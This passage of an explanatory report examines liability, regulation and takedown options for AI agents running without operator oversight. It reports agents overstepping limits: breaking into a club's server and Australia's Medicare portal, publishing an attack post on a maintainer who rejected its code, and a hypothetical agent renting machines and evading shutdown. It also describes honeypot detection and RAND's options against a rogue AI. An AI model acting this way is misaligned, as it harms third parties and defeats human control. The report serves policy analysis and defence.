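The CFAA also lets victims sue. The club's $8,000 bill exceeds the act's $5,000 minimum loss, but the club would still need to prove a violation, including intentional access. A negligence claim is more promising. The club would have to show that the hobbyist owed it a duty of care, that she failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused its loss.

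What counts as reasonable for someone running an agent at home is still unsettled. A court might ask whether the user limited the agent to a list of websites, made it ask before logging in anywhere, or left it unattended for eight hours with the power to run any command. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that breaches by agents will be easier to call foreseeable if they become more frequent. The article makes this point about claims against AI companies, but it applies to users too. Most hobbyists would have been surprised in 2025 if an agent broke into servers, but should be less surprised after the summer of 2026.

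She would have some good defenses. Somebody had left the club's password in a public file, so a court could reduce the damages to reflect the club's own carelessness. Many American courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence, and courts disagree about whether deleted data count as damaged property, so the claim could fail even if she was careless.

California's AB 316 removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously, and makes no exception for private individuals. The hobbyist may still dispute causation, argue that she could not have foreseen the harm, and blame other people, such as whoever published the software. Although she cannot escape liability by saying that the agent decided to break in, she can cite that decision as evidence that nobody could have predicted the break-in, so judges will have to separate the two arguments.

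AB 316 therefore does not make operators automatically liable, but a court could do so by treating the agent as an employee. Employers must pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, so the club would not have to show that the hobbyist was careless. The Ninth Circuit's description of the assistant as a tool weighs against treating agents as employees, although the court expressly left tort claims open (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). If an agent is a tool, its owner's liability depends on how carefully the owner used it.

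Contract law attributes an agent's acts to its operator. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind the person using it, even if no human reviewed the terms. If the hobbyist's agent had bought a bird database for $300, she would probably have to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but it also found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care.

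### Who answers for what an agent publishes?

An agent can harm someone without breaking into a computer system. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

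The operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, this person called the agent a social experiment and denied having ordered the post or read it before publication. The operator had switched the agent among models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The agent ran for six days after the post appeared. Its personality file contained instructions not to back down if it was right and to push back against people who tried to intimidate it.

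If Shambaugh sued for defamation in the United States, he would have to identify a false statement of fact, which would be difficult because much of the post was opinion, and the First Amendment protects opinion. He would also have to show that the operator was at least negligent. The personality file would help him do so, because someone who tells an agent to fight back and lets it publish without review can foresee that it may attack a person who turns it down. The six days would also matter, since the operator could have taken the post down in that time. Nobody is known to have sued, and Shambaugh would first need the operator's name.

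### Should operators be liable even when they were careful?

Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer of the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to someone who owns a tiger and does not lock its cage, according to the Los Angeles Times. In most American states, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable, which means the owner pays for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. For dogs, many states traditionally impose strict liability only if the owner knew that the dog was dangerous. That rule would suit an operator who had received a warning.

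In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Operators would have had to carry insurance and pay compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The European Commission proposed a milder directive in 2022 that would have helped victims prove fault, but abandoned it in 2025. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act focuses on companies. It would classify AI systems as products and allow product-liability claims, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

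Under strict liability, the club would not have to prove that the hobbyist was careless. Operators would also have a reason to limit what their agents can do. But the hobbyist might have to pay for a flaw that only the model's developer could have found, and a hobbyist with no savings could not pay to repair the server. Strict liability makes more sense for companies, which can test their agents, buy insurance and add the cost to their prices.

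Some companies are instead shifting the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes new commercial terms from a major AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A customer that accepts such terms may be unable to recover its losses from the provider, but the terms, like OpenClaw's licence, do not bind an outsider such as the club.

### Can a court order an operator to stop?

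The club could ask for an injunction as well as money. To get the injunction, it would have to show that the harm is likely to happen again, so it would probably fail if the hobbyist had shut the agent down after the email. If she kept restarting the agent, a judge could order her to keep it away from the club's server, preserve its logs and delete the copied records. A complete ban on using agents would probably be wider than necessary.

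*Amazon v. Perplexity* is an example of such an order and how it can fail. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users inside their Amazon accounts. Amazon tried to block it and sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, in which a company had kept accessing Facebook after receiving a similar letter.

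The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, whose servers replied with instructions. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

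The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

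The decision protects the company behind a tool better than the person using it. The hobbyist could not use Perplexity's defence, because her own computer connected to the club's server. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users. He worried that people could face serious legal risk if they had to check their permission to visit every website. His concern is reasonable for shopping, but much less so for a password-protected server.

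An injunction would also remove most of the difficulty over intent. The US Supreme Court held in 1949 that a person can be in civil contempt without having meant to disobey. If the agent returned to the club's server after the order and the hobbyist could have switched it off, she could not defend herself by saying that it had acted on its own. The judge could fine her for each day the breach continued. The club would have to pay a lawyer to obtain and enforce the injunction. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators who commit or attempt hacking offences.

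### What could a regulator do?

The EU's AI Act would not help much either if the hobbyist lived in Munich, because Article 2(10) exempts individuals from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity, such as a private bird project. If she collected the records for a paying client, she would be a deployer.

Even then, she would have few duties. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell its provider and the authorities. That would be a sensible rule for an operator who has received a warning, but it does not apply until December 2027, and collecting bird records is not a high-risk use. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required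 deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A regulator might argue that breaking into a stranger's server is no longer purely personal. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under data protection law in 2014, when it held that using a home security camera to film the public street was not a purely household activity. The comparison is imperfect because the camera's owner had pointed it at the street, whereas the hobbyist did not choose the club's server. If the agent copied members' addresses, the data protection authority could at least investigate, but it would have to establish that she was responsible for processing data she did not know she had.

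In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices in commerce, so it has little authority over a private bird project. No federal agency has general power to inspect an agent on somebody's home computer.

Governments have acted more directly through the workplace. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Chinese authorities had told government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office devices. China's industry ministry had warned in February that badly configured installations were open to attack, but had not banned the software. Also in February, the Dutch data protection authority advised people not to use OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data. In South Korea, Naver, Kakao and other technology companies told their staff to keep it off work devices. Employers can enforce such rules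 because they control the computers and can discipline their staff, but none of these measures would have stopped the hobbyist at home.

### Should operators have to register, buy insurance or hold a licence?

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), comes closest to a registration scheme. The bill proposes an FTC registry of trusted agents, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The draft he circulated in June would put the duty to register on the company that provides the agent and let online platforms block unregistered agents, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. Providers would also have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, CyberScoop reported.

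This scheme might have told the club whom to email. Most people would barely notice it, because the company that sold them the agent would do the paperwork. But the hobbyist put her agent together from free software, so no company would register it for her. If the law treated her as the provider, she would have to keep records in real time and accept duties meant for a business. A registry also mainly helps websites recognise agents that identify themselves, and hers entered with a stolen password. Linking agents to names also threatens privacy, because it could create a record of what people read and buy.

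Drones offer a useful comparison. Americans who fly them for fun must pass a free online safety test and register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, which costs $5 for three years. The weight limit exempts toys from registration. A similar limit for agents would have to depend on what they can do, such as log in to accounts, spend money or run commands without approval. But an operator can change those permissions in a minute, and an inspector cannot see them from outside.

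Insurance would help cover damage that operators cannot pay for themselves. If one home agent in 10,000 caused $50,000 of damage each year, an annual premium of $5 per agent would cover the claims, but not the insurer's own costs. Nobody knows the real figure, and a single agent that spread to many servers could cause far larger losses. Ordinary home insurance usually covers damage to tangible property, so it may not pay for deleted data. Compulsory cover is easier to justify for businesses that run many agents than for one person with a hobby project, for whom it could reasonably be voluntary.

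A licence would be the heaviest burden. Amateur radio operators accept one, but there are far fewer of them than people with a computer that can run an agent, and others can detect their transmissions. Enforcing a licensing exam for people who run agents would mean monitoring home computers, and anyone planning a crime would not take it. A legal duty to stop an agent after a credible warning would place almost no burden on ordinary users until something went wrong, and under it the hobbyist would have had a clear instruction at 9 am. Legislators would have to define a credible warning carefully, because a website owner who merely dislikes agents could send one to every visitor.

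## How can an agent be stopped when nobody responsible for it can be reached?

The police can stop an agent without its operator's help if they can find the machines it runs on and the owners of those machines cooperate. They have often stopped botnets, networks of hacked computers that criminals control remotely, in this way. Stopping an agent is much harder if the machines are in a country that won't cooperate, or if the agent moves to new machines faster than officials can shut down the old ones.

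Suppose somebody uses a stolen credit card to rent a server in Romania, loads an open-weight model onto it and tells an agent to earn money online. The operator then forgets about the agent, which starts breaking into small American companies and using their computers for its own work. The model's developer doesn't see the agent's requests, and nobody reads the emails the victims send to the operator.

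### Who would notice the agent?

An agent's victims might not be able to stop it. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

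| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
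| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI said it spent the four weeks before its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to warn people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undetected without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

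OpenAI found the break-in because it had records to search. Its review covered billions of agent runs, and the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the work, using about 7,000 chips to search some 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age. Nobody holds such records for the agent in Romania, so its victims would have to spot it themselves. That is easier when an agent deletes files or slows a network down than when it changes almost nothing, as the Medicare agent did.

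### Does it matter whether the intruder is an agent?

A victim can close the security hole without knowing who or what came through it, but the authorities need to know whether the intruder was a person, ordinary malware or an AI agent, because that affects what they do next. They can arrest a human hacker. Analysts who understand a piece of ordinary malware can usually predict what it will do, because it follows instructions that its author wrote. An agent is harder to predict because it may try something new after every obstacle. If it uses a hosted model, the provider can cut it off, but somebody has to work out which provider and which account.

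An agent is hard to recognise from outside. Hugging Face's staff could not tell in July what kind of model was attacking them. One way to detect agents is to set up a decoy server containing text that a person would ignore but a language model might obey. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, began trying this in 2024 and also measured reaction times, because a model can answer an unexpected question faster than a person can type. It initially found fewer than ten likely agents among millions of attempted break-ins. The method would miss an agent that ignores planted instructions and waits before it answers. Many attacks also involve both a human and a model, with the human choosing the target and the model writing the commands.

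Wrongly blaming a foreign government for an AI agent's attack could have serious consequences. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Knowing who was behind the attack proved key to dealing with other countries.

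### How would investigators find the machines?

Investigators would start with the internet addresses in the victims' logs. An address usually leads to a hosting company or an internet provider, which may know who the customer is. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes two tools American prosecutors use to learn more. A warrant under the Stored Communications Act requires a provider to hand over customer records, as one did in 2023 for servers behind the Qakbot botnet. A court order can also authorize a "pen-trap" device, which records the addresses that connect to a machine, but not what they send. Those addresses can reveal other machines in the same network.

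The first address investigators trace may belong to an innocent person. SocksEscort, a criminal service, sold access to hacked home routers so that its customers' traffic seemed to come from those homes. It infected 369,000 devices in 163 countries over about 16 years before American and European authorities closed it in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026). They seized 34 domain names and 23 servers in seven countries. An agent with a little money could hire a service like this, and investigators would have to trace its traffic through several strangers' routers before they reached Romania.

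### What can an American judge authorise?

Judges normally issue search warrants only for property in their own district. A botnet can have victims in all 94 federal districts, and the Justice Department argued that it could not coordinate 94 warrants at once. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one magistrate judge authorise remote searches of computers across the country. It sets two conditions:

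- investigators are looking into a violation of 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5), the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about damaging computers;
- the computers they want to search are ones that somebody has damaged without authorisation, in five or more districts.

The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying, but not deleting. Judges have still let prosecutors remove malware. To break up Cyclops Blink, a botnet of thousands of network devices that they attributed to Russian military intelligence, prosecutors asked to copy the malware as evidence, delete it and block remote access to the devices. They had to clean only the smaller group of devices that passed on commands, which cut Russia off from the rest.

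Investigators normally have 14 days to carry out a warrant. They must make reasonable efforts to tell the owners of the computers, which can mean posting a notice on the FBI's website. A judge can let them delay telling the owners for up to 30 days.

Rule 41(b)(6)(B) would let the FBI clean the American companies' computers in the example if those computers were in at least five districts. It would not cover the rented server, because nobody hacked it. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* explains that another branch of the rule applies when someone has concealed a computer's location by technological means. That could help while the FBI did not know where the server was, but once agents traced it to Romania, they would need Romanian help.

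Intent is a less obvious problem. Like the hobbyist with the bird records, the forgetful operator may not have meant to cause damage or get unauthorised access, in which case nobody has violated section 1030(a)(5). This hardly matters at first, because a break-in gives investigators good reason to suspect a crime. But if they learn that the agent chose its victims by itself, they must tell the judge, and their next warrant application will be weaker even though the agent is just as dangerous. Congress could solve this by allowing warrants based on the damage to the computers, regardless of intent.

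Private companies can also go to court. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an injunction against Trickbot, a botnet that spread ransomware, relying on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, intellectual property law and several tort claims. Microsoft did not know the operators' names, so it sued unnamed defendants and got an order that hosting companies could carry out. A victim of an AI agent could do the same without finding the operator, but would need good lawyers and enough technical evidence to identify the servers, which small companies usually lack.

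### What if the machines are abroad?

An American warrant gives the FBI no authority over a server in Romania. But both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty with about 80 members that requires each to keep a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests. The FBI could use it to quickly ask the Romanian police to have the server's data preserved. Romanian officials would then seize the server under their own law. The hosting company might act sooner, since it can close an account for using a stolen credit card.

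China and Russia have not joined the convention. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised each other timely answers to requests for help with cybercrime, and set up a hotline for requests that stalled. In September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China specifically for AI incidents. It would most likely help prevent misunderstandings. An American official could tell Beijing that an out-of-control agent had caused an attack from an American data centre, or ask about an attack from Shanghai. But a channel for messages does not oblige either government to switch anything off. Each would also hesitate to share evidence that revealed how it watches the other's networks.

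Cooperation works best between governments that already trust each other. On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly routers, web cameras and video recorders. *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers while the Canadian and German authorities pursued the suspected operators. The botnets had sent more than 300,000 commands to flood other computers with traffic. Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and other companies helped the investigation (The Hacker News, *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets*, 2026). Smaller operations continue, such as the Justice Department's removal of the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers in November (Phillips, *Justice Department strips malware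 blamed for US cyberattacks*, 2026).

### What came back after the takedowns?

Botnets often return if their operators stay free. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took over several hundred servers behind the Emotet botnet, which had infected more than 1.6 million computers. In April, they used those servers to send the infected computers a file that removed the malware. Emotet returned in November, when the operators of another botnet, Trickbot, began installing it on computers they already controlled.

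Trickbot survived Microsoft's injunction. By 18 October 2020 Microsoft had disabled 62 of the 69 servers it first identified. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one of them within days. It could do so only because it kept watching for new servers and because hosting companies kept responding.

The agent in Romania could be harder to deal with than either botnet. Hacked computers in a botnet usually wait for orders, so cutting off the command servers makes them harmless. Similarly, closing the account of an agent that relies on a hosted model would stop it, but this agent has its own weights and its own goal. Any copy with a machine and an internet connection can continue, even if officials shut down all the others.

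Tricks that exploit fixed programming are also less reliable against AI agents. The infected computers in the Kelihos botnet passed instructions to each other instead of relying on a central server. The FBI fed them false routing information until they would connect only to a server it controlled. An agent that noticed it was getting no useful answers might look for another route.

An agent can rent new machines without waiting for a person. If it added one an hour, it would have 336 more in the 14 days investigators have to carry out a warrant. Money limits this growth. At 50 cents an hour for a suitable machine, 100 of them would cost $36,000 a month, and a hosting company closes an account when the card stops working. An abandoned agent that earns nothing will therefore probably stop running. One that steals cryptocurrency or hijacks other people's computers could last much longer, so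 investigators should target its payment accounts as well as its servers.

### Can the law reach software that nobody controls?

In the leading American case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, some users of Tornado Cash, software for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, sued the Treasury after it sanctioned the software in 2022. The core of Tornado Cash consisted of smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain. The developers had permanently given up their power to change these programs in 2020.

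On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not "property" that the Treasury could block under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the judges accepted that criminals may abuse the software. The court left it to Congress to update the law.

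*Van Loon* protects much less than its reputation suggests. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the ruling's reasoning may not apply where somebody keeps some control over a network, and somebody has such control over nearly every AI agent. A language model needs far more computing power than a blockchain of this kind can supply, so it has to run on an ordinary machine, whose owner can switch it off. The server in Romania and the agent's credit with a hosting company are plainly property. The ruling would matter more if an agent kept its money or its instructions in an unchangeable smart contract, because officials could not seize the contract or make anyone alter it.

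The government also prosecuted Roman Storm, one of the founders. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. According to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*, prosecutors then asked to retry him on both in October 2026.

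Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on every charge. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* describes a hearing on the request in April 2026. His lawyers argued that he had maintained a lawful business whose customers happened to include criminals. Prosecutors replied that his work had helped money launderers and he had profited from them. The judge did not decide that day.

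The dispute concerns what Storm did after the software became public, as well as his writing of it. On that reasoning, a volunteer who uploads a harness and does nothing more with it faces less legal risk than someone who charges a fee and keeps improving a service for agents trying to avoid shutdown. But a divided jury is weak evidence for any general rule about developers. The prosecution also did not stop the software, which kept running while Storm was on trial. An agent with its own machines and money would also keep running if the police arrested its author.

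### Would identity checks help?

If cloud companies had to verify their customers, officials could find out who had rented a machine. This would help most when the operator is careless but honest, because someone could phone and ask them to switch the agent off. It would help less against criminals, who can use stolen documents or rent from a reseller. The Biden administration's unfinished 2024 rule concerned American cloud companies and their foreign customers, so it would not have covered a Romanian host.

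Identity checks might also slow an agent that tries to rent machines. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the best models in its RepliBench tests could already rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks. Models have improved much since then, and a check that asks only for a photograph of a passport may no longer be much of an obstacle. A video call with a human would be better, but expensive for hosts that sell servers for a few dollars a month. Governments could reasonably require it only for customers who rent many powerful chips.

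An agent can attach a digital signature to its requests so that a website knows which company or person is behind it. Like Senator Warner's proposed registry, this helps only with agents that identify themselves. Websites could refuse unsigned requests, but they would also turn away many people who have good reasons to browse anonymously.

Credentials that expire are more useful here, because they work even if nobody can find the operator. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that companies should give each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, and passwords or keys that expire. If the operator forgets about the agent, nobody renews them and the agent loses access. Cloud and payment companies could make expiring credentials the default for agents. Expiry would not affect machines that the agent has hacked, and it fails if the operator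 lets the agent renew its own keys.

### Would faster reporting help?

Australia is considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. With a deadline of 72 hours from discovery, like the one in New York's law, the Medicare warning would have come almost four weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered what its agent had done.

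Governments also need somebody to receive the report. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They then took four days to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. According to documents described by Information Age, the agency had still not involved the national AI Safety Institute on 19 September, when the minister's office asked about it. The agency's head of cybersecurity also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. Some secrecy is sensible until an agency has repaired the flaw, but a reporting law should make somebody responsible for warning other possible victims.

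When no company is watching an agent, the first report will come from a victim. A small business is unlikely to know whether to call the police, its internet provider or a cybersecurity agency. A single public contact point that is open at night and can reach hosting companies abroad would probably help such a victim more than another duty on large developers.

### Could a government switch off the internet?

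If an agent had spread around the world and threatened huge numbers of people, a government might consider disabling infrastructure that everyone uses. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary and considers only the most extreme emergencies.

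His first option is a nuclear explosion high above the ground, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal building without windows reduces the field inside it tenfold, so the data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

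Shutting down the internet is less destructive, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. He considers three methods:

- **Stop the routing.** The largest network companies could withdraw the announcements that tell traffic where to go. Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Disable the address book.** Computers use the domain name system to turn a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an agent could save the numerical addresses and use them directly.
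- **Disconnect the cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would still work.

Any of these measures would interfere with banking, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run factories and power stations. They would also only contain the agent, so people would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

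The third option is to fight the agent with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the agent needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete its copies. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, but they do not exist yet, and a hunter/killer AI weak enough to control might be too weak to defeat the agent. Such programs can also disrupt the networks they are meant to protect. Welchia, a much simpler program released in August 2003, was a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms exploited, but it generated so much traffic that it clogged networks.

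Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable against an agent that has spread worldwide, so governments should focus on preventing such spread and on planning with other countries before a crisis. He left local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, out of his analysis, but notes that they would probably be better whenever officials can identify the target. Much of the planning therefore concerns routine details, such as whom to call at a foreign hosting company at any hour and what evidence that company would accept before switching off a customer's server.
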